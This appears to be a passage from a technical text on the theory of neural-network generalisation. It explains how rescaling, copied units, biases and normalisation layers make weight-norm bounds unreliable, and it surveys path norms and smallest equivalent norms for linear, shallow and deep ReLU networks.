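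A tight bound also does not necessarily explain why a network generalises. The error on held-out data is usually a much better estimate of the expected loss than any norm-based bound, but Gastpar and colleagues point out that it offers little insight into why an algorithm generalises. *Position* raises a similar concern about the tightest bounds for deep networks, which come from compression. These bounds add the training error of a compressed, quantised version of the network to a penalty for its complexity. In the experiments, the compressed network's training error was large and grew towards the test error as the training set got bigger, while the complexity penalty hardly changed on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The bound was therefore close to the test error largely because compression had introduced mistakes on the training data that the original network does not make.

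### Shrinking the norm by copying units

Norms that can be made arbitrarily small are a more serious problem than the overly large norms discussed so far. Suppose every function in a class has a representation with norm below $\epsilon$, for every $\epsilon>0$. Limiting the norm to $B$ excludes no functions, because the class is the same for all $B>0$. Any valid bound that depends only on the norm must therefore cover the worst function in the class, even at norm $\epsilon$. Taking the infimum of the norm over each function's representations does not help, since it is zero for every function.

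This cannot happen to the Euclidean norm in a ReLU network of fixed size. If that norm goes to zero, all the weights go to zero, and so does the output on every input. But it can happen to other measures if the network can grow.

Neyshabur and colleagues show how in the proof of their 2015 lower bound. Measure each layer by the largest Euclidean norm of any unit's incoming weights, which is the case $p=2$, $q=\infty$ of their group norm, and multiply over the layers. In the running example at $c=1$, the two layers have norms 1 and $\sqrt2$, so the product is $\sqrt2$. Now replace the output unit with $H$ hidden copies of itself and add a new output unit that averages them. The output stays the same, because the average of $H$ equal numbers is that number and $f$ is never negative. The norm of the second layer also stays the same, since each copy has the same incoming weights as the original.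 The new output unit has $H$ weights of $1/H$, with norm

$$\sqrt{H\cdot\frac1{H^2}}=\frac1{\sqrt H}.$$

The product has fallen from $\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt{2/H}$. We can repeat the step by making $H$ copies of the averaging unit and averaging those. Each added layer divides the product by another $\sqrt H$. With $H=100$ and four added layers, the product is $\sqrt2/10{,}000$, or about 0.00014.

If the function takes negative values, the ReLU in the copies would set them to zero. We can avoid this by using $H$ copies of the unit and $H$ copies with the opposite sign, combined with weights $1/H$ and $-1/H$. This works because $\mathrm{relu}(z)-\mathrm{relu}(-z)=z$. Each added layer then divides the product by $\sqrt{H/2}$.

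A network can therefore fit arbitrary labels even when its product in this norm is small. For example, a ten-dimensional cube with coordinates $\pm1$ has 1,024 corners, and a network can have one hidden unit for each corner, with that corner's coordinates as weights and a bias of $-9$. Each unit outputs 1 at its own corner and 0 at all the others. If the outgoing weights are the desired labels, each $1$ or $-1$, the network outputs every label correctly. With the biases counted as weights, the product is $\sqrt{91}\cdot32\approx305$. Adding two layers of 1,222 units each brings the product just below 1, and wider layers would bring it below any other positive limit. The same construction works for cubes of any dimension, so with unlimited width and at least three layers the class has infinite capacity for every positive limit on the product.

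This construction does not refute the 2015 theorem, because the theorem's bound includes the width. For $p=2$ and $q=\infty$, the bound contains a factor $\sqrt H$ for every layer after the first, which cancels the factor $1/\sqrt H$ from copying. Only a version without the width would be false. For Frobenius norms, no width factor is needed. The $H$ copies multiply the norm of their layer by $\sqrt H$, the averaging unit contributes $1/\sqrt H$, and the product in the running example stays at 2.

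Spectral norms alone are also not enough to bound capacity. Golowich and colleagues prove that if each layer has a spectral norm of at most $M_l$ and a width of $h$, the Rademacher complexity can be at least of order $R\sqrt{h/n}\,\prod_lM_l$. A bound based on spectral norms must therefore include another quantity, such as the width or the correction factor in the spectral complexity of Bartlett and colleagues.

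### Biases that cost nothing

Products of norms can fail even in a small network of fixed size, if the hidden layers have biases. Xu and Wang (2018), in *Understanding Weight Normalized Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, give the example

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x-1).$$

If we count biases as weights, the layers of the network for $f$ have Frobenius norms 2 and $\sqrt3$, and their product is about 3.46. The function $f+99$ needs an output bias of 100 instead of 1, which raises the product to about 200. But rescaling can undo this increase. If we divide the incoming weights and biases of the hidden units by 100 and multiply their outgoing weights by 100, the network still computes $f+99$. The layers now have norms 0.02 and $100\sqrt3$, so the product is again about 3.46.

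With a factor $t$ in place of 100, the network computes $f+t-1$ with the same product of norms, however large $t$ is. The Rademacher complexity is then infinite, because the random signs have a positive sum with positive probability, and whenever they do, adding a larger constant to the function improves the match without limit. Xu and Wang prove the same for any limit on the product, any matrix norm and any number of hidden layers. The earlier theorems about products are still correct, since they assume networks without biases in the hidden layers, but applying them to a network with such biases would give false guarantees.

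### Weights before a normalisation layer

In networks with batch normalisation, shrinking the weights requires no extra units or biases. *Norm matters* (2018) points out that the normalisation cancels any positive factor in a unit's incoming weights, so only their direction affects the later layers. The network can therefore compute any of its functions with these weights in an arbitrarily small ball around zero. The earlier reason why the norm cannot shrink to zero does not apply here, because the normalised output does not approach zero as the weights do. Without the small constant that implementations add, the output is undefined at $w=0$.

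Weight decay therefore loses its usual justification. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, considers the penalised loss $\mathcal L(w)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. Replacing $w$ with $\alpha w$ leaves the first term unchanged and multiplies the second by $\alpha^2$, so we can make the penalty as small as we like without changing the function. The penalty does not favour simpler functions. With layer normalisation, which normalises over the units of a layer, this result holds only if we scale the whole weight matrix by one factor. It does not extend to the scale parameters of the last normalisation layer, which affect the output.

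Weight decay still affects training in these networks by changing the size of the steps. The gradient is inversely proportional to the norm of the weights, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the direction of $w$ as much as a step with learning rate $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ would if $w$ had norm 1. Van Laarhoven calls $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ the effective learning rate. In a simple model of the end of training, random gradients increase the norm while weight decay reduces it, and the norm settles at a value proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$. Reducing the weight decay $\lambda$ by a factor of 16 therefore doubles the norm. The final norm then depends on the ratio of two training settings and does not measure the complexity of the function.

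Dividing $\eta$ by the square of that length gives an effective learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If this rate is what matters, the best $\eta$ should be inversely proportional to $\lambda$. Van Laarhoven found this prediction accurate for stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10, using a network with four convolutional layers. Settings with the same effective learning rate had roughly the same test error. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every update, the effect of $\lambda$ almost disappeared, except at large values. The experiments are small, but they isolate the mechanism well and show that weight decay can change how a network generalises even where the norm does not restrict the function.

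### Bounds for weight-normalised networks

Theorists who study normalised networks have to limit some other quantity. Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization*, analyse weight-normalised networks with $L$ hidden layers of width $m$, in which unit $i$ computes

$$\phi\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt m}\,\frac{w_i\cdot h}{\lVert w_i\rVert}\right)$$

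from the previous layer's output $h$. The activation $\phi$ is smooth, 1-Lipschitz and zero at zero, as tanh is. The output layer is an ordinary weight vector within distance $\rho$ of its initial value, which has length 1. For squared loss, inputs of length 1 and labels between $-1$ and 1, they bound the generalisation gap by

$$4(2+\rho)(1+\rho)\,\frac{\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1}{\sqrt n}+2\big(1+(1+\rho)^2\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

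The bound does not include the norms of the stored hidden weights, so multiplying those weights by a million does not change it. With ten hidden layers, 50,000 examples, $\rho=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 0.65, for a loss that can be as large as 9.

The factor $\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1$ comes from Golowich's theorem. No product of norms accompanies it because, after normalisation, each hidden layer has $m$ rows of length $1/\sqrt m$ and so has a Frobenius norm of exactly 1. The product over all layers therefore reduces to the norm of the output layer, which is at most $1+\rho$. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues contrast their bound's mild dependence on depth with the exponential dependence of bounds for ordinary networks. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of weight normalisation, because the improvement comes from restricting the class to networks whose hidden layers have Frobenius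 norms of at most 1. Golowich's bound also avoids exponential growth for ordinary ReLU networks that meet this restriction.

Xu and Wang allow a larger scale. In their networks, every hidden layer has norm $c$, biases included, and the output layer has norm at most $c_o$. Separate limits rule out the trick with the biases, because the output layer can no longer grow while the hidden layer shrinks. For $k$ hidden layers and $c>1$, their bound is of order

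$$c_o\,c^k\sqrt{\frac kn}$$

when they use Frobenius norms and treat $c$ as a constant. The number $c_oc^k$ takes the place of the product of the trained norms, and it still grows exponentially with depth. At $c=2$ and $k=10$ the factor $c^k$ is 1,024. At $c=1$ that growth disappears, but the biases have a price: the bound is of order $k^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ with them, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for networks without them.

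Salimans and Kingma's original weight normalisation gives each unit a trainable scale $g$, which Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues replace with the constant $1/\sqrt m$. If the scales are trainable, the Frobenius norm of a layer is the Euclidean norm of its vector of scales. A bound of this type then contains the product of those norms over the layers, and rescaling individual neurons in a ReLU network can make that product as large as before.

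## The smallest norm among equivalent networks

If one function has many weight norms, an obvious repair is to use the smallest. For a measure $\alpha(w)$ of the weights and a fixed architecture, the smallest equivalent norm of a function $f$ is

$$\alpha(f)=\inf\{\alpha(w):f_w=f\}.$$

Equivalent parameters have the same infimum of the norm by definition, and norm-based bounds that hold for all weight vectors at once remain valid when this infimum replaces the norm. It is hard to compute because it is taken over all equivalent parameters, and for most deep ReLU networks nobody has a complete description of them. The minimum over rescalings alone is much easier to find, but it can be far larger.

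### Balancing units and layers

Rescaling a hidden unit with incoming weights $a$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$ by $c$ changes its share of the sum of squares to

$$c^2\big(\lVert a\rVert^2+b^2\big)+\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{c^2}\ \ge\ 2\,\lVert v\rVert\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2+b^2},$$

by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The two sides are equal when the two terms on the left are equal. So where the sum of squares is smallest, the incoming weights of every hidden unit (with the bias) have the same sum of squares as its outgoing weights. In the running example the first unit has $c^2$ coming in and $1/c^2$ going out, which balance at $c=1$.

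In a deeper network, balancing one unit unbalances its neighbours, so we have to balance the units repeatedly. After a rescaling, each squared weight is $w^2d_i^2/d_j^2$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the factors of the units at its two ends. This is a smooth convex function of the logarithms of the factors, and so is the sum of the squared weights. The sum therefore has no false minima, and if rescaling any single unit cannot lower it, rescaling several together cannot either.

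Neyshabur and colleagues, in their 2015 paper on capacity, show that balancing also connects the overall norm $\mu_{p,q}$, which adds over layers, with the product of layer norms $\gamma_{p,q}$. For every function that a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases can compute,

$$\mu_{p,q}(f)=L^{1/q}\,\gamma_{p,q}(f)^{1/L}.$$

The left side is at least as large as the right because, as noted earlier, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives $\mu_{p,q}(w)\ge L^{1/q}\,\gamma_{p,q}(w)^{1/L}$ for all weights, and therefore also for the infima. For the other direction, take any $w$ that computes $f$ with $\gamma_{p,q}(w)>0$ and set

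$$\widetilde W_k=\gamma_{p,q}(w)^{1/L}\,\frac{W_k}{\lVert W_k\rVert_{p,q}}.$$

The $L$ factors multiply to 1, so this is a layer-wise rescaling and the function stays the same. Every layer now has norm $\gamma_{p,q}(w)^{1/L}$, which makes the overall norm exactly $L^{1/q}\gamma_{p,q}(w)^{1/L}$. Choosing $w$ with $\gamma_{p,q}(w)$ as close to $\gamma_{p,q}(f)$ as we like completes the proof. (If $\gamma_{p,q}(w)=0$, one of the matrices is zero, so $f$ is zero and so are both sides.)

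In the running example, every equivalent network has the form $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(c_1,c_2)$, $W_2=(1/c_1,1/c_2)$, up to reordering. The Frobenius product has its smallest value, 2, when $c_1=c_2$. The formula therefore gives $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2=2$ for the smallest Euclidean norm, which matches the norm at $c_1=c_2=1$.

A limit on the sum of squares therefore defines the same class of functions as a suitable limit on the product of Frobenius norms, but the two quantities scale very differently. In a balanced network with ten layers, raising the overall norm by 10% multiplies the product by $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$.

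### The path norm

We can build invariance to neuron-wise rescaling into a measure by multiplying weights along paths before adding anything up. Let $\Phi(w)$ be the vector of path products, with one entry for each path from an input to the output. The path norm is

$$\phi_p(w)=\lVert\Phi(w)\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{e\in\text{path}}|w_e|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose we rescale a hidden unit by $c$. A path through that unit uses exactly one of its incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights, so the product of the weights along the path gains factors $c$ and $1/c$, which cancel. Other paths use none of these weights. Every entry of $\Phi(w)$ therefore stays the same, and so does the path norm. In the running example, both non-zero entries are 1, so $\phi_1=2$ for every $c$.

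The path norm is also a smallest norm. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, a paper that proposes a rescaling-invariant training method, compare it with the per-unit norm $\mu_{p,\infty}(w)$, the largest $p$-norm of any unit's incoming weights. For a layered network with $L$ layers and one output,

$$\phi_p(w)=\min_{w'\sim w}\ \mu_{p,\infty}(w')^L,$$

where $w'\sim w$ means that $w'$ is a rescaling of $w$.

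To see why, let $s(u)$ be the sum of the $p$-th powers of the path products over all paths from the inputs to a unit $u$. It equals 1 for each input, and for other units it satisfies

$$s(u)=\sum_{t\to u}|w_{t\to u}|^p\,s(t).$$

If every unit's incoming weights have a $p$-norm of at most $m$, then $s(u)\le m^p$ in the first layer, $s(u)\le m^{2p}$ in the second, and $s\le m^{Lp}$ at the output. Hence $\phi_p\le m^L$. Because rescaling does not change $\phi_p$, this bound also holds for the smallest $m$ that any rescaling can reach.

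A suitable rescaling attains this limit. Starting from the inputs, divide each hidden unit's incoming weights by their $p$-norm and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Now $s(u)=1$ for every hidden unit, so $\phi_p$ is simply the $p$-norm of the output unit's incoming weights. A layer-wise rescaling can then spread this number evenly, which leaves every unit with norm $\phi_p^{1/L}$. (A unit with no non-zero incoming weights cannot be normalised, but rescaling can make its outgoing weights as small as we like. The minimum is then an infimum.)

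In the running example with $p=1$ and $c=1$, both hidden units have a norm of 1 and the output unit has a norm of 2. The square of the maximum is 4, so these weights are not yet balanced in this sense. Multiplying $W_1$ by $\sqrt2$ and dividing $W_2$ by $\sqrt2$ gives every unit a norm of $\sqrt2$. The square of the maximum is then 2, which equals $\phi_1$.

The first half of the proof also shows that the path norm never exceeds the product of the layers' largest per-unit norms. It can be much smaller. For example, the network with $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(s_1,0)$ and $W_2=(0,\,s_2)$ always outputs zero. Its layer product is $s_1s_2$, but its path norm is 0 because every path contains a zero weight.

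Neyshabur and colleagues also bound capacity with the path norm for $p=1$. For $d$ inputs with coordinates between $-1$ and 1 and networks without biases, the Rademacher complexity of the class $\phi_1\le\phi$ is at most

$$2^L\,\phi\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d)}{n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\phi=2$, twice this value is 0.084 for every $c$. The bound from the product of Frobenius norms was somewhat tighter at $c=1$, at 0.056, but rose to 23.9 at $c=1000$.

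A measure that is invariant to rescaling may still not be useful. Averaging $H$ copies of the output unit, as described earlier, leaves $\phi_1$ at 2 but lowers $\phi_2$ from $\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt{2/H}$. A limit on $\phi_2$ therefore excludes no functions if the network has at least three layers and its width is unlimited.

Even for $p=1$, if a unit feeds several later units, we can give each of them its own copy without changing any path product. So every function has a network of smallest path norm in which no hidden unit feeds more than one other unit. Neyshabur and colleagues regard this as a drawback, because limiting the path norm does nothing to encourage the reuse of features. People usually expect deep networks to do well by computing a feature once and using it in many places.

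### Computing it without listing the paths

The networks in the *Path-SGD* experiments on MNIST had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 4,000 units and 10 outputs. That makes about 19 million weights but 125 billion paths. The recursion for $s(u)$ avoids the list, because it is an ordinary forward pass in disguise:

1. Replace every weight $w_e$ by $|w_e|^p$.
2. Feed in a vector of ones.
3. Add up the outputs and take the $p$-th root.

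The activations have no effect because no value in this modified network is negative. For $p=1$ in the running example, the hidden units output $c$ and 1, so the network outputs $\tfrac1c\cdot c+1\cdot1=2$.

### Paths that cancel

The path norm is still not a property of the function, because adding a pair of units that cancel raises it without changing the function. Adding $M\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)-M\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$ to the running example raises $\phi_1$ from 2 to $2+2M$. At $M=100$, the term that was 0.084 becomes 8.5. Rescaling cannot undo this increase, because the path norm is already a minimum over rescalings.

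Exact copies are easy to find and merge in a network with one hidden layer, but the problem is more general. The slopes of a ReLU network are signed sums of path products, whereas the path norm adds up the absolute values of these products. In the MNIST network above, 16 million paths connect each input to each output. If all of their products had the same size and the weights had independent random signs, the products would be uncorrelated, so their signed sum would typically be about 4,000 times the size of one product. The sum of their absolute values would be 16 million times the size of one product.

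### Path norms of ImageNet networks

Early definitions of the path norm did not cover the networks people actually use. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, extended it to any ReLU network whose connections contain no loops, with biases, pooling and skip connections, though not attention. Each part needs a small change:

- **Biases.** A bias starts a path of its own at its unit. Rescaling multiplies the bias by $c$ and divides the next weight by $c$, so the product stays the same.
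- **Skip connections.** These simply add shorter paths.
- **Max pooling.** The forward pass has to add the pooled values instead of taking the largest. With two inputs of 1 and weights of 1, the maximum is 1, but there are two paths and the path norm is 2.
- **Batch normalisation.** After training, this layer only multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed numbers, so it counts as an ordinary layer with weights and biases.

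For a loss that is $M$-Lipschitz in the outputs and networks with $\phi_1\le r$, they bound the expected generalisation gap by

$$\frac{4\sigma}{n}\,M\,C\,r.$$

The factor $\sigma/n$ is at most $1/\sqrt n$ times the larger of 1 and the largest absolute input coordinate. The factor $C$ grows roughly as the square root of the depth, so this bound doesn't have the factor $2^L$ that appears in the 2015 bound. The proof first rescales the network so that each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias have a norm of 1 or 0, then removes the units one at a time.

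Gonon and colleagues evaluated this on ResNets, a family of image classifiers with skip connections, trained on about 1.27 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. The factor in front of $M$ and the path norm is small, from 0.088 for the 18-layer ResNet to 0.23 for the 152-layer one. The path norms themselves are enormous:

| Layers in the ResNet | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 250 |
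| 34 | overflow | 110 |
| 50 | overflow | $2.0\times10^8$ |
| 101 | overflow | $2.9\times10^9$ |
| 152 | overflow | $8.9\times10^{10}$ |

"Overflow" means that the value exceeded about $3.4\times10^{38}$, the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. For the 18-layer network and the cross-entropy loss, where $M=\sqrt2$, the bound is about $1.6\times10^{29}$. The training loss of such networks is typically between 1 and 2, so a useful bound would need a path norm of about 10 or less. Bounding the classification error through the margin did not help at any threshold tried.

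Removing weights lowers the path norm, since setting a weight to zero removes every path through it. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly pruned the smallest weights of the 18-layer ResNet and retrained it. After 19 rounds, $\phi_1$ had fallen to about $10^{17}$. Test accuracy was better than that of the full network during the first 11 rounds, so good performance does not require a path norm of $10^{30}$. But $10^{17}$ is still far too large to give a useful generalisation guarantee.

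They attribute part of the looseness to the worst case behind the bound, in which every input activates every path at once. They also suggest looking for bounds based on $\phi_2$, which is much smaller. By the copying argument, however, a valid bound of this kind would also have to include the width or some other quantity, and that factor could offset much of the gain.

### Distances between path vectors

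The path vector can also measure the distance between two networks. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, prove that

$$\lVert f_w(x)-f_{w'}(x)\rVert_1\ \le\ \max(\lVert x\rVert_\infty,1)\ \lVert\Phi(w)-\Phi(w')\rVert_1$$

if no weight or bias is positive in one network and negative in the other. Take the running example at $c=1$ and at $c=1000$. Their largest difference in a single weight is 999, so a bound based on the ordinary distance between weights would allow a large difference between their outputs. Their path vectors are identical, and the right-hand side is zero, as it should be.

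The condition on the signs is necessary. The networks $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ have weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Both path products are 1, but at $x=1$ the outputs are 1 and 0. Different functions can therefore have the same path vector. Equivalent networks can also have different path vectors when paths cancel.

Pruning preserves the signs and never increases the magnitude of a path product, so the distance is $\lVert\Phi(w)\rVert_1-\lVert\Phi(w')\rVert_1$, which can be computed with two forward passes. In the running example at $c=1000$, pruning by size would first remove the outgoing weight 0.001, the smallest non-zero weight. This lowers the path norm from 2 to 1, so the inequality bounds the change in output by 1 on inputs with coordinates between $-1$ and 1. The output on $(1,0)$ changes by exactly this much, falling from 1 to 0.

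One can also derive generalisation bounds from the inequality by covering the set of path vectors separately for each sign pattern. According to Gonon and colleagues, the bounds obtained directly this way are looser than their 2023 result.

### Two linear layers

To go beyond rescaling, we need a class of networks whose equivalents we understand completely. The simplest has two layers with no activation between them, so that $f(x)=W_2W_1x=Ax$. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as the rank of $A$, then

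$$\min_{W_2W_1=A}\ \tfrac12\big(\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\big)=\sum_i\sigma_i(A),$$

where $\sigma_i(A)$ are the singular values of $A$. Their sum is called the nuclear norm.

The proof is short. Write $A=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of the non-zero singular values. Setting $W_2=U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $W_1=\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$ reaches the stated value. No other factorisation does better, because

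$$\sum_i\sigma_i(A)=\mathrm{tr}\big(U^\top W_2\,W_1V\big)\le\lVert W_2\rVert_F\,\lVert W_1\rVert_F\le\tfrac12\big(\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\big).$$

The shear from the comparison of norms shows that the minimum over rescalings can be far above the minimum over all equivalent networks. Let $W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ and $W_2=W_1^{-1}$ with $t=100$, so that the two layers together return their input. Half the sum of squared weights is 10,002. Rescaling each hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms lowers this to $2\sqrt{1+t^2}\approx200$. The minimum over all equivalent networks is the sum of the singular values of $W_2W_1$, which is 2 because the product is the $2\times2$ identity matrix.

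With $L$ linear layers, the smallest sum of squares is $L\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L}$. Layers that each have singular values $\sigma_i(A)^{1/L}$ can attain this value. Horn's inequality for the singular values of products and the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means show that no smaller value is possible. As the network gets deeper, the exponent $2/L$ approaches zero, so $\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L}$ approaches the rank of $A$.

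### Shallow ReLU networks

A similar calculation works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using the creases of the function. If the norm excludes the biases, balancing every unit reduces half the sum of squares to $\sum_i|v_i|\,\lVert a_i\rVert$. The function fixes the signed sum of $v_i\lVert a_i\rVert$ over all the units that share a hyperplane, since this is the strength of the crease there. The sum of $|v_i|\,\lVert a_i\rVert$ over those units is at least the absolute value of the signed sum. Adding the absolute strengths of all the creases therefore gives a lower bound on half the sum of squares for every such network that computes the function, however wide.

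The running example has two creases of strength 1, so half its sum of squares is at least 2 at any width, and the weights at $c=1$ attain this minimum. The cancelling pair, with output weights $M$ and $-M$, doesn't change the minimum because it adds nothing to the strength of any crease.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, found the exact minimum for functions of one variable. They allow unlimited width and count functions that such networks can approximate as closely as desired. The smallest value of half the sum of squares is

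$$\max\left(\int_{-\infty}^\infty|f''(x)|\,dx,\ \ |f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|\right).$$

For a piecewise linear function, the integral is the sum of the absolute changes in slope. The second expression is needed because a straight line has no changes in slope, but a network still needs units to represent it. For $f(x)=x$, the integral is 0 and the second expression is 2, which is the weight penalty of $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$.

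The formula follows from looking at each point $b$ separately. Scale all incoming weights to $1$ or $-1$, and let $p(b)$ and $q(b)$ be the total outgoing weight of the units that switch at $b$ and are active to its right and to its left, respectively. Both kinds bend the function in the same way, so $p+q=f''$. Far to the right only the first kind is active, and far to the left only the second, which gives $\int(p-q)\,db=f'(\infty)+f'(-\infty)$. The cost at $b$ is

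$$|p|+|q|=\max\big(|p+q|,\ |p-q|\big).$$

Integrating shows that the total is at least each of the two expressions in the formula. To reach the larger of them, we make $p-q$ proportional to $|f''|$ with the required integral. (For a straight line, we can place $p-q$ anywhere.)

This describes the functions that weight decay favours if the optimiser finds the best solution and the biases are not penalised. Savarese and colleagues prove that, among all functions that pass through a given set of points, the one that joins neighbouring points with straight lines, with suitable slopes at the two ends, has the smallest penalty. Other functions usually reach the same minimum, because a gradual change from one slope to another has the same penalty as a sudden one. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, and both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 but computed different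 functions.

Because the biases are not penalised, adding a constant to $f$ changes neither expression. A class of functions defined by a limit on the smallest norm therefore includes every constant shift of its members, and its Rademacher complexity is infinite for the same reason as in Xu and Wang's example. A generalisation bound needs a separate limit on the constant. Savarese and colleagues also warn that penalising the hidden biases would substantially change their results.

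With more inputs, the creases lie along hyperplanes in every direction. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, separate them with the Radon transform $\mathcal R$, which integrates a function over each hyperplane and is also the basis of medical CT scans. If the network has an additional linear term whose weights do not count, the smallest cost for a sufficiently smooth function of an odd number $d$ of inputs is, up to a constant factor,

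$$\big\lVert\,\partial_b^{\,d+1}\,\mathcal R\{f\}\,\big\rVert_1,$$

where $b$ is the position of the hyperplane along its normal direction. A more general definition covers other functions and even $d$. Nakhleh and Nowak, whose work on deep networks comes next, report that a 2021 paper by Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak arrived at the same class of functions through the total variation of a derivative in the Radon domain.

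The cost is finite for every function whose derivatives up to order $d+1$ have finite integrals in absolute value. For bumps of fixed height and radius $\epsilon$, it grows like $1/\epsilon$. Surprisingly, it is infinite for typical piecewise linear functions that vanish outside a bounded region, if there are at least two inputs. An example is the pyramid

$$\mathrm{relu}\big(1-|x_1|-|x_2|\big).$$

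The pyramid's creases end at the edge of its base, whereas a unit in a shallow network makes a crease along an entire line. With a second hidden layer, five units are enough to compute the pyramid. Four compute $\mathrm{relu}(\pm x_1)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(\pm x_2)$, the fifth combines them, and the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases, is 9. Ongie and colleagues use a function of two inputs to prove this kind of separation between depths. The smallest equivalent norm therefore depends on the architecture as well as the function, and it can be infinite at one depth but small with one more layer.

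### Deep networks

For deeper networks, theorists have had more success with the path norm than with the sum of squares. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, start from the set $\mathcal B_1$ of linear functions $w\cdot x+b$ with limited $w$ and $b$, on a bounded set of inputs. The set $\mathcal B_L$ then contains all combinations

$$\sum_kv_k\,\mathrm{relu}(f_k),\qquad f_k\in\mathcal B_{L-1},\qquad\sum_k|v_k|\le1,$$

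and their limits. The norm of a function is the smallest factor by which we have to enlarge $\mathcal B_L$ to include it. For ReLU, this is the smallest path norm (with $p=1$, apart from how the first layer is measured) of networks with $L$ layers and any width that compute or approximate the function. The path norm of a particular network is therefore only an upper bound, and a cancelling pair can raise that upper bound without affecting the norm.

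With more than two layers, scaling up the function raises the smallest sum of squares less than proportionally. Multiplying every layer of a bias-free network with $L$ layers by $a$ multiplies the function by $a^L$ but the sum of squares by only $a^2$. With ten layers, doubling the function raises the smallest sum of squares by just 15%. Greg Ongie and Rahul Parhi proved in 2026, as Nakhleh and Nowak report, that beyond two layers the smallest sum of squares gives only a quasi-norm, which satisfies the triangle inequality up to a constant factor. The same holds for linear layers, where the exponent $2/L$ is below 1 for $L>2$.

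The two measures are still related. If $S$ is the sum of squares, including the first layer's biases, Nakhleh and Nowak show that their norm is at most

$$\Big(\frac SL\Big)^{L/2}.$$

The running example reaches this limit at $c=1$, where $S=4$, $L=2$ and both sides equal 2. The bounds on the capacity of $\mathcal B_L$ therefore also apply to networks with a limited sum of squares.

Their most striking result concerns functions of one variable. Going from two layers to any greater depth enlarges $\mathcal B_2$ by at most a fixed constant factor, however many layers there are. This seems to contradict a well-known advantage of deep networks. The tent function

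$$g(x)=2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)-4\,\mathrm{relu}(x-\tfrac12)$$

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times takes 20 hidden units and produces a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. But the slopes of the zigzag are $\pm1024$, and its 1,023 creases each change the slope by 2,048, so their absolute strengths add up to about 2.1 million. By the theorem, every network that computes this zigzag has a path norm of at least a fixed fraction of that number, whatever its depth. The sum of squares conceals this growth, because it increases only in proportion to the number of layers.

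Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that many results on the benefits of depth rely on scale that compounds from layer to layer. For inputs with several dimensions, their theorem limits how quickly a function with a small norm can oscillate along any line. They also prove that, for any $N$ training examples in which identical inputs have identical labels, at least one of the smallest-norm networks that fit the examples has at most $N^{L-\ell}$ units in each hidden layer $\ell$. With three layers ($L=3$) and 100 examples, the limit is 10,000 units in the first hidden layer and 100 in the second.

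The formula of Savarese and colleagues gives the norm of a shallow function of one variable, but none of these results gives the norm of a particular deep function of several variables. For a trained deep network, we have only upper bounds, such as the network's own path norm, and these can be large, as they are for the ResNets.

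## Which of the equivalent networks training selects

We made the networks with enormous norms in the earlier examples by hand. In practice, nobody multiplies a unit's incoming weights by 1,000 before deploying a trained network. Training returns one particular parameter vector for each function it finds, so a defender of weight norms can accept the earlier points about equivalent parameters and still argue that the norm may track generalisation well on those vectors.

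Experimental evidence supports the idea that training tends to select networks that are simple in some such sense. Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017), in *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to classify every training image correctly, but the test error kept falling as they added more units. They argue that most of the weight settings that fit the data in a large network would generalise very badly, so the optimiser must be reaching a solution of low "complexity". They suggest that a norm may be the right measure of this complexity.

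The norm is informative in this way only if training selects consistently among equivalent parameters. Otherwise two trained networks could compute the same function and have very different norms. For ReLU networks, a short calculation shows how consistent the selection is.

### What gradient flow conserves

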